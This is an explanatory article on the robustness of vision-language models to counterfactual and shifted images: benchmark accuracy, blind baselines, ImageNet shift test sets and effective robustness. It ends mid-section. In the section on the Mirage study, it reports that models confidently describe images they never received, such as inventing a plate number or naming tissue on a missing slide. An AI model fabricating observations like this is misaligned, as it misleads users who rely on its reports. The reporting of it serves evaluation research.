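# Robustness of vision-language models to counterfactual and out-of-distribution images

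## What is a vision-language model, and what does its accuracy score measure?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and either scores how well the two match or answers in words. People use VLMs to sort photographs, read charts and documents, and ask questions about pictures, and developers compare them mainly by their accuracy on public test sets. A model with high accuracy can still make strange mistakes. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five leading VLMs realistic pictures of three-legged birds from their test set, VLMBias, and asked how many legs each bird had. Four of the models did not answer correctly for any of the 23 birds, and one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered "two" every time. Yet all five scored 100% on unaltered pictures of familiar subjects, which makes it unclear what that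 score measured.

### Two designs

A contrastive model compares an image with a set of captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP. One network, the image encoder, turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and a second, the text encoder, turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The model then computes the vectors' cosine similarity, their dot product after each is scaled to length one. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

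To train CLIP, Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and fed them to the model in batches of 32,768. In a batch of N pairs, there are N² ways to match an image with a caption, and only N of them are real pairs. Training raises the similarity between image and caption in the real pairs and lowers it in the other N² − N. The model only has to pick the right caption out of the batch, not reproduce its wording.

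CLIP classifies a new photograph the same way. The user writes one caption per category, such as "a photo of a heron" and "a photo of a crane", and CLIP picks the caption with the highest similarity to the image. If s_k is the similarity with caption k, the probability of that caption is exp(s_k/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all captions. The model learns the temperature τ in training, and Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a caption whose similarity is 0.02 higher than another's is about seven times as probable. The accuracy score depends on the wording of the captions as well as on the model. Putting "A photo of a" before the bare category name raised CLIP's accuracy on one large test by 1.3 points.

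A generative VLM writes its answer, and the chatbots that people now use for questions about images are of this type. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical case, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. An image passes through it in three steps:

1. A vision encoder computes feature vectors for small regions of the image.
2. A projection, here a small two-layer network, compresses each block of 2×2 features into one "visual token", a vector of the size that the language model uses for pieces of words.
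3. The language model receives the visual tokens together with the question and writes the answer one token at a time.

The Qwen team first trained only the projection, on about 67 billion tokens, then trained the projection, encoder and language model together. Some generative VLMs have no separate encoder. The 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, maps raw patches of 48×48 pixels into the language model's input space with a single matrix multiplication.

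The language model at the end of the chain matters for the three-legged bird because it has learned a great deal from text, including facts about how things look. Vo and colleagues point out that a language model can learn from text alone that a chicken has two legs or that the US flag has 50 stars. A generative VLM shown a picture of a bird can therefore get the number of legs from either the visual tokens or what it learned in training, and the answer "two" doesn't reveal which source it used.

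### What accuracy estimates

Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. If each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0, accuracy is the mean score. When the questions are a random sample from a larger population, accuracy estimates the probability p that the model will correctly answer any other question drawn from that population. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n questions. At 80% accuracy on 900 questions, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so p probably lies within 2.6 points of the measured accuracy.

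A larger test shrinks this error, but the estimate still holds only for questions drawn in the same way from the same population. Suppose that one bird picture in a thousand shows an unusual number of legs. A model that fails on every such picture loses 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy, which is too small to notice on a test of 900 questions. If the test contains no such pictures, the model loses nothing. Radford and colleagues write that a dataset measures performance on a task "on a specific distribution". Their example is a dataset of house numbers from Google Street View, which tests how well a model reads numbers in Street View photographs. Measuring how well it reads handwritten numbers on envelopes would require another test.

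Developers rank models on standard benchmarks, which are fixed public test sets. Two kinds come up often. One is image classification, where the model assigns each picture to a category from a closed list. The classic example is ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories and 1.28 million labelled examples for training. In 2021, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of those examples, matching a well-known classifier trained on all of them.

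The other kind is visual question answering, where the model gets an image and a question. For *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) had more than 50 university students gather about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects from textbooks and online sources. About 94% are multiple choice, so scores should be compared with random guessing, which gets 22.1% on the 900 validation questions. Student experts who could consult their textbooks scored between 76.2% and 88.6%, while GPT-4V, one of the strongest models when the benchmark came out, scored about 56%. Models have improved quickly since then. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives 76.9% for its 31-billion-parameter model and 49.7% for the largest model of the previous generation. Part of that rise may come from thinking mode, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, since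 only the newer model used it.

MMMU is designed to test perception, knowledge and reasoning together. When Yue and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes, they attributed 35% to errors in perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. A model with more knowledge of chemistry should do better on such a test, so a rise in the score does not necessarily come from better use of the image.

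### Four ways to depart from the test set

A distribution shift is a change in the population of images between the reference test set and the images a model is given later. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image differs from the reference data in source, style or condition. For example, a pencil sketch of a bird is OOD for a benchmark of photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on several shifted sets, including ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in a variety of scenes. They judged the classifiers partly by effective robustness, which is the accuracy on shifted images beyond what a model's accuracy on the standard test set predicts.

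Whether an image counts as OOD depends on the reference dataset. ImageNet has few sketches, but the hundreds of millions of web images used to train a VLM very likely include some. The same caution applies to *AdaLoop* (2026), which reports results on 24 visual tasks, among them jigsaw completion and paper folding, each in an in-distribution and an OOD version. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.6% on the in-distribution versions and 80.6% on the OOD versions, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 71.3% and 48.7%. Both drops are large, but the models were tested without any training on the tasks, so some of the drop may simply reflect harder items in the OOD versions.

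Image corruption degrades a picture without changing the scene it shows. Examples include noise, blur, artificial fog and heavy JPEG compression. Taori and colleagues treat corruptions as "synthetic" distribution shifts, because they alter existing images, and contrast them with "natural" shifts, which use unmodified ones. A bird photograph blurred by software is a corrupted image, but the case is less clear if the blur came from camera shake. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) lists naturally blurry photographs separately from common corruptions, and artistic renditions, such as sketches, as another group.

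A counterfactual image shows a familiar subject with one known fact changed, and the original image is its unaltered, typical counterpart. To make the three-legged birds, Vo and colleagues had an image generator draw each bird from the side and then add one leg. They kept only pictures in which the extra leg was clearly visible. A counterfactual subject can also exist in real life, as three-legged dogs do, if it is rare enough that the usual answer of four legs remains a safe guess.

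An adversarial image is one that an attacker has optimised to fool a model, usually by changing pixels very slightly. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) reports that such an attack reduces a standard CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet from 74.90% to 0.00%. These attacks require a deliberate search for the model's weak points. They are a security problem with its own literature, and they have little bearing on why a model miscounts the legs in a clear picture.

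| Picture of a bird | What differs from an ordinary photograph | Type | Correct number of legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil sketch | Style | Distribution shift | 2 |
| Photograph blurred by software | Image quality | Corruption | 2 |
| Realistic picture with an added leg | One fact about the bird | Counterfactual | 3 |
| Photograph with optimised pixel changes | Pixel values chosen to cause an error | Adversarial | 2 |

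The last column matters most for what follows. A sketched or blurred bird is harder to recognise, but a model that recognises it can still answer correctly by giving the usual number of legs. Only the counterfactual image makes that number wrong. The bird in it is still easy to recognise, which may make the mistake more likely.

### Counting and recall

A prior is an expectation, learned in training, about what is usually true of a subject, and the prior answer is the one this expectation favours. For the number of legs on a bird, the prior answer is "two", which is right for the original image and wrong for the counterfactual one. Priors can also be about direction or spatial relations. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) sorts its test images by whether the correct answer agrees or conflicts with the prior answer, and finds that accuracy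 is lower on the conflicting images, by 47.4 points for direction questions and 42.0 points for spatial-relation questions.

Suppose two models are asked how many legs a bird has in pictures of ordinary birds. One finds and counts the legs, while the other recognises a bird and recalls that birds have two legs. Both answer "two" every time and score 100%, however many ordinary birds the test includes. A single clear picture of a three-legged bird would distinguish them, because the counting model would answer "three" and the recalling model would still answer "two".

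Real models probably mix counting and recall. Suppose a model counts on a share c of the pictures and recalls on the rest, and that its counts are right with probability m on either kind of image. If recall is always right on originals and always wrong on counterfactuals, accuracy is cm + (1 − c) on originals and cm on counterfactuals. Neither accuracy alone is enough to determine c, but the difference between them is 1 − c, the share of answers that came from recall.

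This crude model fits recent data surprisingly well. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 VLMs on 554 pairs of original and counterfactual images, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the originals and 49.5% on the counterfactuals. The 42.1-point gap implies that about 42% of answers came from recall, and the VLMs gave the prior answer on 39.1% of the counterfactual images. People scored 98.9% on the originals and 97.5% on the counterfactuals.

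Alzahrani and colleagues also show that accuracy on the original images alone can mislead someone choosing a model to count what is in a picture. With reasoning switched off, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of all 16 models on the original images, at 96.9%. On the counterfactual images it scored 47.5%, while the open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 64.6%.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), which pairs its images in the same way, uses the original image to check that the question is answerable. A model that cannot count the legs of a normal bird may not understand the question or may be unable to make out thin legs, and then its failure on the altered bird would tell us little about priors. Even with that check, one wrong "two" does not prove recall, since the model may have overlooked the third leg, so the pattern over many images is better evidence. In the tests by Alzahrani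 and colleagues, wrong answers other than the prior answer made up only 11.4% of responses to the counterfactual images, less than a third as many as the prior answer. If poor counting were the only cause, the errors should have been more widely spread.

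## Can a model score well on a benchmark without looking at the image?

A model can score well on many commonly used benchmarks without the image. To test for this, researchers remove the image, keep the question and answer options, and score the model again. The resulting accuracy is the blind baseline. A blind baseline close to random guessing suggests that the questions require the image, while a much higher one means that the model can get some answers from the wording, from general knowledge or from having seen the questions in training. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured an average blind baseline of 51.2% for five recent models, most of them small, on MMMU, a college-level test where random guessing gets about 22%. The average was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams.

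### The mirage study

The strongest claims about blind accuracy come from *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a Stanford group. *Mirage* tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME are general benchmarks, and the last two use frames from videos. The other three are VQA-RAD (yes/no questions about radiology images), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions).

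Asadi and colleagues tested each model on every question with the images and again without them. The second prompt was otherwise identical and didn't mention that the images were missing. For MMMU-Pro, it still included the instruction to answer "based on the provided image(s)". Without the images, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with them. On individual benchmarks, this ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

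A separate test, Phantom-0, measured how often models detect that an image is missing. It has 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", but no images. GPT-5 judged the replies and flagged any that mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. On average, over 60% of replies did neither and described an image that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave a Texas plate number. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a non-existent slide as kidney, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate of such replies rose to between 90 and 100% for most models. They saw the behaviour less often in the companies' chat products than through the APIs used for the tests. Phantom-0 tests whether a model acknowledges that it has no image, so a model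 could do badly on it while reading real images well.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 public training questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions, it beat every leading VLM in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. This shows that a model can infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions. The result provides little evidence about who reads X-rays better, because the radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source.

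Blind accuracy also depends on how the tester withholds the image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks where they tried this. A blind baseline measured this way may therefore be too low. The researchers suspect that a model uses different cues when it responds as if an image is there, but they did not examine the model's internals.

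### How much of the ratio is guessing?

Some of the score a model keeps without images comes from lucky guesses. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* did not account for this when it concluded that the image contributed "only the remaining 20 to 30 percent" of performance in the study. For example, a hypothetical model might score 80% with images and 58% without them on four-option questions. Its ratio is 58/80, or 72.5%, which is within the range that Asadi and colleagues reported. Random guessing alone would earn 25% in both conditions. After subtracting that, the model keeps 33 of 55 points, or 60%.

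The corrected ratio is (b − g)/(s − g), where s is the accuracy with images, b the accuracy without them and g the accuracy of random guessing. The correction matters most for yes/no questions such as those in VQA-RAD. A model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would have a ratio of 67% and a corrected ratio of zero.

Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of their models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks, so the same correction can be applied to real data. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, with g set to 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, and 20% for the other two benchmarks, which have five.

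| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
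| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

The corrected ratio averages 47% over these nine pairs, down from 63% before the correction, which is still high for a model with no image. The counts don't fit one of the paper's main claims, that blind accuracy exceeded the gain from images in every pair. For Gemini 3 Pro, images added 39.9 points to a blind score of 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM, and 36.7 points to 32.1% on MicroVQA. The claim fails for these two pairs unless the counts come from a different run. Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest accuracy with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them, so its lead over the other two models can't have come from better blind accuracy.

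Even the corrected ratio doesn't measure how much a model used the image when it had one. The blind baseline measures how much of its score a model could have earned without looking, but the model might work out an answer from the wording when it has no image and read the same answer off the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that reliance on the image cannot be observed directly from the output, and infers it by comparing a model's answers with and without the image. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

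### Earlier attempts to make the image matter

A model could answer many questions in VQA, the first large dataset for visual question answering, without looking at the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy, because the people who wrote the questions were looking at the pictures and tended to ask about things that were there.

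Goyal and colleagues built a second version, VQA v2, from pairs of images. For each question, a worker looked through 24 images similar to the original and picked one for which the same question had a different answer. If one picture shows a man playing tennis, its partner might show a man playing baseball. A model given only the question has to answer the same way for both images, so it gets at least one wrong. On VQA v2, the accuracy of a text-only model trained on the old data fell from 48.2% to 41.4%, and that of the best image-using system from 60.4% to 54.2%.

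The pairs made the answers more varied, but common answers in the training set were still common in the test set. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) therefore rearranged the data into VQA-CP, where the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. In the version based on the original VQA, "tennis" is the most frequent sport in training and "skiing" in the test. In the version based on VQA v2, the text-only model dropped from 43.0% to 16.0% and the best system from 59.7% to 36.3%. This design works when researchers control all the question-answer pairs a model learns from, but current VLMs learn their priors from enormous collections of web data that researchers cannot rearrange for one test.

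*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) instead filtered existing questions, some of which contained their own answers, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" The team gave eight language models 22,401 questions from six benchmarks, without the images, and discarded every question that more than two models answered correctly. Human reviewers then chose 1,500 of the remaining 11,607 for a new benchmark, MMStar. The 22 language models tested on MMStar without the images scored between 7% and 26%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The very low scores are partly due to refusals to answer.

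### Leaked test questions

A model can also answer without the image because the benchmark's questions and answers were in its training data. This can happen unintentionally, since benchmarks are public and developers train on data from the web. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* proposed measuring leakage during multimodal training as the VLM's accuracy without images minus the accuracy of the language model it was built from, or zero if the difference is negative. The reasoning is that training on images shouldn't make a model better at answering without them. The VLM Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, 17.9 points more than its language model, and only 44.8% with them.

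This measure probably exaggerates leakage. A plain language model may refuse a question about a picture it doesn't have, or answer in a format that the scoring program can't read. When the same researchers first showed Sphinx-X-MoE's language model two worked examples, its score rose from 25.7% to 35.1%, which would shrink the gap from 17.9 points to 8.5. The remaining gap may come partly from leakage and partly from knowledge that the VLM picked up legitimately from other training data.

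More recent evidence is also indirect. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM rose when the instructions named the benchmark. They think the model had learned the benchmarks' typical patterns and perhaps some leaked questions. These two problems need different remedies, since new questions written in the old style would stop a model from recalling leaked answers but not from using the patterns.

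### Do the filters work?

Filtering out questions that models can answer without the image lowers the blind baseline for a while. MMMU-Pro was meant to be one of the harder benchmarks to pass blind. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that its designers began by removing MMMU questions that text-only models answered correctly. The three models in the table still score 45 to 50% on it without images. A filter removes only the questions that the models used for filtering can answer, and later models, trained with more knowledge, can answer some of those that remain.

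Yuan and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models on a pool of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Five models answered each question eight times without the image, and the team dropped any question with average accuracy above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions, which removed 41% of the pool. Further filters removed questions that almost every model got right and questions with faulty answers, leaving 7,262. The ranking of 27 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the full pool and the filtered set. Text-answerable questions seem to raise most models' scores by similar amounts, so they distort the scores more than the ranking.

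Asadi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about rankings with their own filter, B-Clean, which deletes a question if any of the compared models answers it correctly without the image. It removed about three quarters of each of three benchmarks, and the order of the models changed on two of them. This is weaker evidence than the correlation over 27 models. A single lucky guess is enough to delete a question, and if three models guessed at random and independently among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the questions. The two changes in order also depend on gaps of 1.1 and 2.0 points in sets of 428 and 514 questions, where the standard error of a single score is over 2 points.

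Brown and colleagues argue that an ordinary blind test misses patterns that a model could learn from a benchmark's questions and answers. They split the questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four and test it on the fifth, repeating this until every question has been tested. This training raised the blind score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in which over half of the counting answers are "2". It added nothing on MMMU, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions blind. Blind success on MMMU therefore seems to come mostly from knowledge acquired in pretraining, while VSI-Bench has a pattern in its answers.

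Patterns of this kind are easier to remove. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to cut 54% of VSI-Bench, targeting questions with predictable answers. For a VLM trained on similar questions, the score without vision fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while the score with vision fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap grew from 12.4 points to 16.7, but stayed at 12.4 when the same number of questions was deleted at random. On MMMU, their automated pruning did no better than random deletion.

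New questions can be even harder to answer without the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 visual reasoning tasks, tested GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort without the images. The model passed only 4 tasks on all three attempts and 67 at least once, and many of those 67 had two possible answers. Older question formats are still easier to answer without the image. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test of expert knowledge, reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 45.2% with images and 20.4% without.

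### Why rare pictures barely affect the score

A blind baseline that scores at chance doesn't prove that a model examines the detail it is asked about. The question "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't reveal whether the animal is a bird or a dog, so a blind model has to guess and the question passes the filter. A model that sees the image can use it only to identify the animal, then recall how many legs that animal usually has instead of counting them.

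Changing the image can be a better remedy than filtering out a question that models can answer without it. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the colour of a sidewalk, where "gray" is the likely answer even without the picture. A filter would delete the question, but keeping it and showing a blue sidewalk would test whether the model uses the image.

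Standard benchmarks contain few such pictures. When Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2, workers found no suitable partner image for 22% of the questions. Often the object was too small to turn up in similar images, but sometimes the required picture was rare, such as one with a banana that isn't yellow.

Suppose that 1% of a test's images are atypical, and that the prior answer is wrong for those images and right for all the others. A model that always gives the prior answer scores 99%. A model that actually counts, and is right 97.5% of the time on both kinds of image, ranks lower. The counting model scores higher only when more than 2.5% of the images are atypical.

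A model may rely partly on the image and partly on what is typical. If a share r of the images is atypical, and the model's accuracy is a on typical images and c on atypical ones, its overall accuracy is (1 − r)a + rc, which is r(a − c) below its accuracy on typical images. Alzahrani and colleagues measured average accuracies of 91.6% on original images and 49.5% on counterfactual ones. With these values for a and c, and r at 1%, overall accuracy is 91.2%, 0.4 points lower than on typical images, even though the model is wrong on about half of the atypical ones.

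A test would need about 18,000 questions for a 0.4-point drop to equal twice the standard error. Even then, the overall score wouldn't show that atypical images caused the drop, because a few badly written questions would lower it just as much. On a test consisting entirely of 200 counterfactual images, the standard error at 49.5% accuracy is 3.5 points, so a 42-point drop is easy to detect at about 12 times the standard error.

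## How much accuracy is lost when images come from a different distribution?

The loss ranges from a few points to almost the whole score, depending on how the images differ and what the model was trained on. Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet. Classifiers trained on it lose 11 to 14 percentage points on new photographs collected in nearly the same way, and far more on sketches or on objects in odd positions. CLIP, which was trained on web images and their captions, loses much less, and researchers still disagree about why.

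### Five new test sets for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, ImageNet-V2, by trying to repeat the process used to create ImageNet. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from about the same period, and gave paid online workers the same labelling instructions. The best classifier in their comparison scored 82.9% on the old test set and 72.2% on the new one. AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

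Bad luck in drawing the images can't explain drops of this size, because with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval extends at most one point either way. A more worrying possibility was that developers had overfitted to the old test set, having tuned their classifiers on it for almost ten years. Newer classifiers, which had gone through more rounds of tuning, should then have lost more than older ones. In fact they lost slightly less. The relation that Recht and colleagues fitted was

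new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%,

so each point gained on the old test set was worth 1.11 points on the new one.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images in ImageNet-V2 were slightly harder than the originals. When they built a test set from only the easiest candidate photographs, the classifiers scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test set. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, so the extra difficulty seems to affect classifiers much more than people.

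The other four test sets each change something on purpose. For *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), workers photographed objects in their homes, following randomly chosen instructions about background, object rotation and camera position. A chair in ObjectNet may be tipped over, for example, while ImageNet mostly shows chairs upright and in their usual places. On the 113 of ObjectNet's 313 categories that also occur in ImageNet, ImageNet classifiers' performance dropped by 40 to 45%. Some of ObjectNet's labels may be wrong, but Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop remains after allowing for this.

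ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R change the style of the images. Wang, Ge and colleagues suspected that classifiers rely on texture more than on overall shape. For ImageNet-Sketch, introduced in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), they collected sketch-like images, which keep the shape but lose most of the texture, in the same categories as ImageNet. AlexNet scored 12.0% on them, according to *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020), and a training method that Wang and colleagues designed to discourage reliance on local texture raised this to only 13.1%. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), has 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, such as toys, in various styles.

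ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified. Its creators call them "natural adversarial examples" in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), the creators ran ResNet-50 on user-tagged photographs and deleted every one that it classified correctly or got wrong with low confidence. They then removed by hand the pictures that showed several objects, which left 7,500 images in 200 categories.

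Radford and colleagues tested their best CLIP model on all five sets and compared it with ResNet-101, a larger version of ResNet-50. The two models have the same accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test.

| Test set | What differs from ImageNet | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, same procedure | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
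| ObjectNet | Background, rotation and viewpoint | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches instead of photographs | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that fooled ResNet-50 | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

ImageNet-R has 200 categories and ImageNet has 1,000, so ImageNet-R has fewer wrong answers to choose from. CLIP's 88.9% accuracy on ImageNet-R therefore doesn't mean that toys and paintings are easier for it to classify than photographs.

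ResNet-101's 2.7% on ImageNet-A also needs careful interpretation, because the dataset's creators selected images that ResNet-50, a very similar network, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while scores rose steeply above that point. A model that makes different mistakes from ResNet-50 has an advantage on this test even if it makes just as many mistakes overall.

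### Accuracy on the line

A classifier's ImageNet accuracy predicts its ImageNet-V2 accuracy almost exactly. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation between the two across 219 models. The full study covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and several kinds of shift. For satellite photographs taken in later years, a line explained 98.4% of the variation. Training a model for longer or on more images from the same source moved it along the line but not above it.

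The line is straightest when accuracy is rescaled. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so the last few points are harder to gain than points in the middle. Miller and colleagues therefore plotted Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2.

They also worked out a simple model in which such a line appears. Suppose there are two categories, y = +1 and y = −1, and each image is a list of d numbers. The images in a category follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ assigns each image x a category by the sign of θ·x, and its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)).

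Now let the distribution shift, so that μ becomes αμ + βΔ and σ becomes γσ. Here Δ is a random direction of length one, and α, β and γ are fixed positive numbers. Substituting these into the formula for accuracy gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(standard accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given θ, so the last term shrinks roughly as 1/√d. That leaves a straight line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 90% standard accuracy gets 81.5% on the shifted images, and one with 70% gets 64.3%.

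The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining data may contain information about the shift, which can put a model above the line. They also note that the relation can become highly non-linear if someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the models under test. Counterfactual images come close to this case because their creators change the facts that models are likely to assume. That may be why Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on Alzahrani and colleagues' original images but scored 17.1 points below Gemma 4 31B on the counterfactual ones.

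Accuracy doesn't follow a line under some natural shifts either. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise tumours in tissue slides, then tested them on slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among classifiers with 95% accuracy on the hospitals used in training, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance for a yes/no question, to 95%. Standard accuracy would therefore be of very little help to a hospital choosing among these classifiers.

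The correlation between standard and shifted accuracy can even be negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when the training data are noisy and many features are irrelevant to the category. A model that fits the noise more closely may then gain accuracy on standard images but lose it on shifted ones. The linear relation observed on the ImageNet test sets may therefore not hold for a new kind of image, so accuracy on those images has to be measured directly.

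### Effective robustness

A high score on ObjectNet doesn't mean a model is unusually robust, because better classifiers usually do better on shifted images too. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 75% on shifted images and another whose accuracy drops from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

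Their measure compares each model with what the line predicts. Let acc₁ be a model's standard accuracy and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted images. They fit a line to ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet and call its prediction β(acc₁), a function unrelated to the constant β in the previous formula. Effective robustness is then

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

A model on the line has ρ = 0. Both models in the table have 76.2% standard accuracy, for which the fit by Recht and colleagues predicts an ImageNet-V2 accuracy of β = 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4%. ResNet-101 scored 64.3%, so its effective robustness is −0.1 points. CLIP scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness is 5.7 points. CLIP still lost 6.1 points compared with its ImageNet accuracy, about half of ResNet-101's loss.

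Because the two models have equal ImageNet scores, the prediction β is the same for both on ImageNet-Sketch, which has the same categories as ImageNet. The difference in their effective robustness is therefore the difference in their accuracy, and CLIP's is 35.0 points higher than ResNet-101's. For ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the accuracy difference is only an approximation, because these sets use only some of ImageNet's categories and the two models may not be equally accurate on those.

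Few classifiers before CLIP had much effective robustness. Taori and colleagues tested 86 that used special methods to improve robustness, and most gained nothing on natural shifts. The main exceptions among accurate classifiers were trained on much more data. One trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. But more data didn't always help. A network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

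Training can also raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on shifted images. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames, where an ordinary classifier often changes its answer from one frame to the next. But for one common type of network, this training lowered accuracy on the same frames by 8.5 points on average. The models' effective robustness was high mainly because their standard accuracy had fallen so far. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a method produces.

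### Why did CLIP lose so little?

One explanation is that CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labelled examples, so it couldn't learn patterns that hold only in ImageNet. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, compares ordinary classifiers to a student who has revised only from past exam papers. Radford and colleagues tested this idea by using ImageNet's labels to fit a simple classifier to CLIP's unchanged image features.

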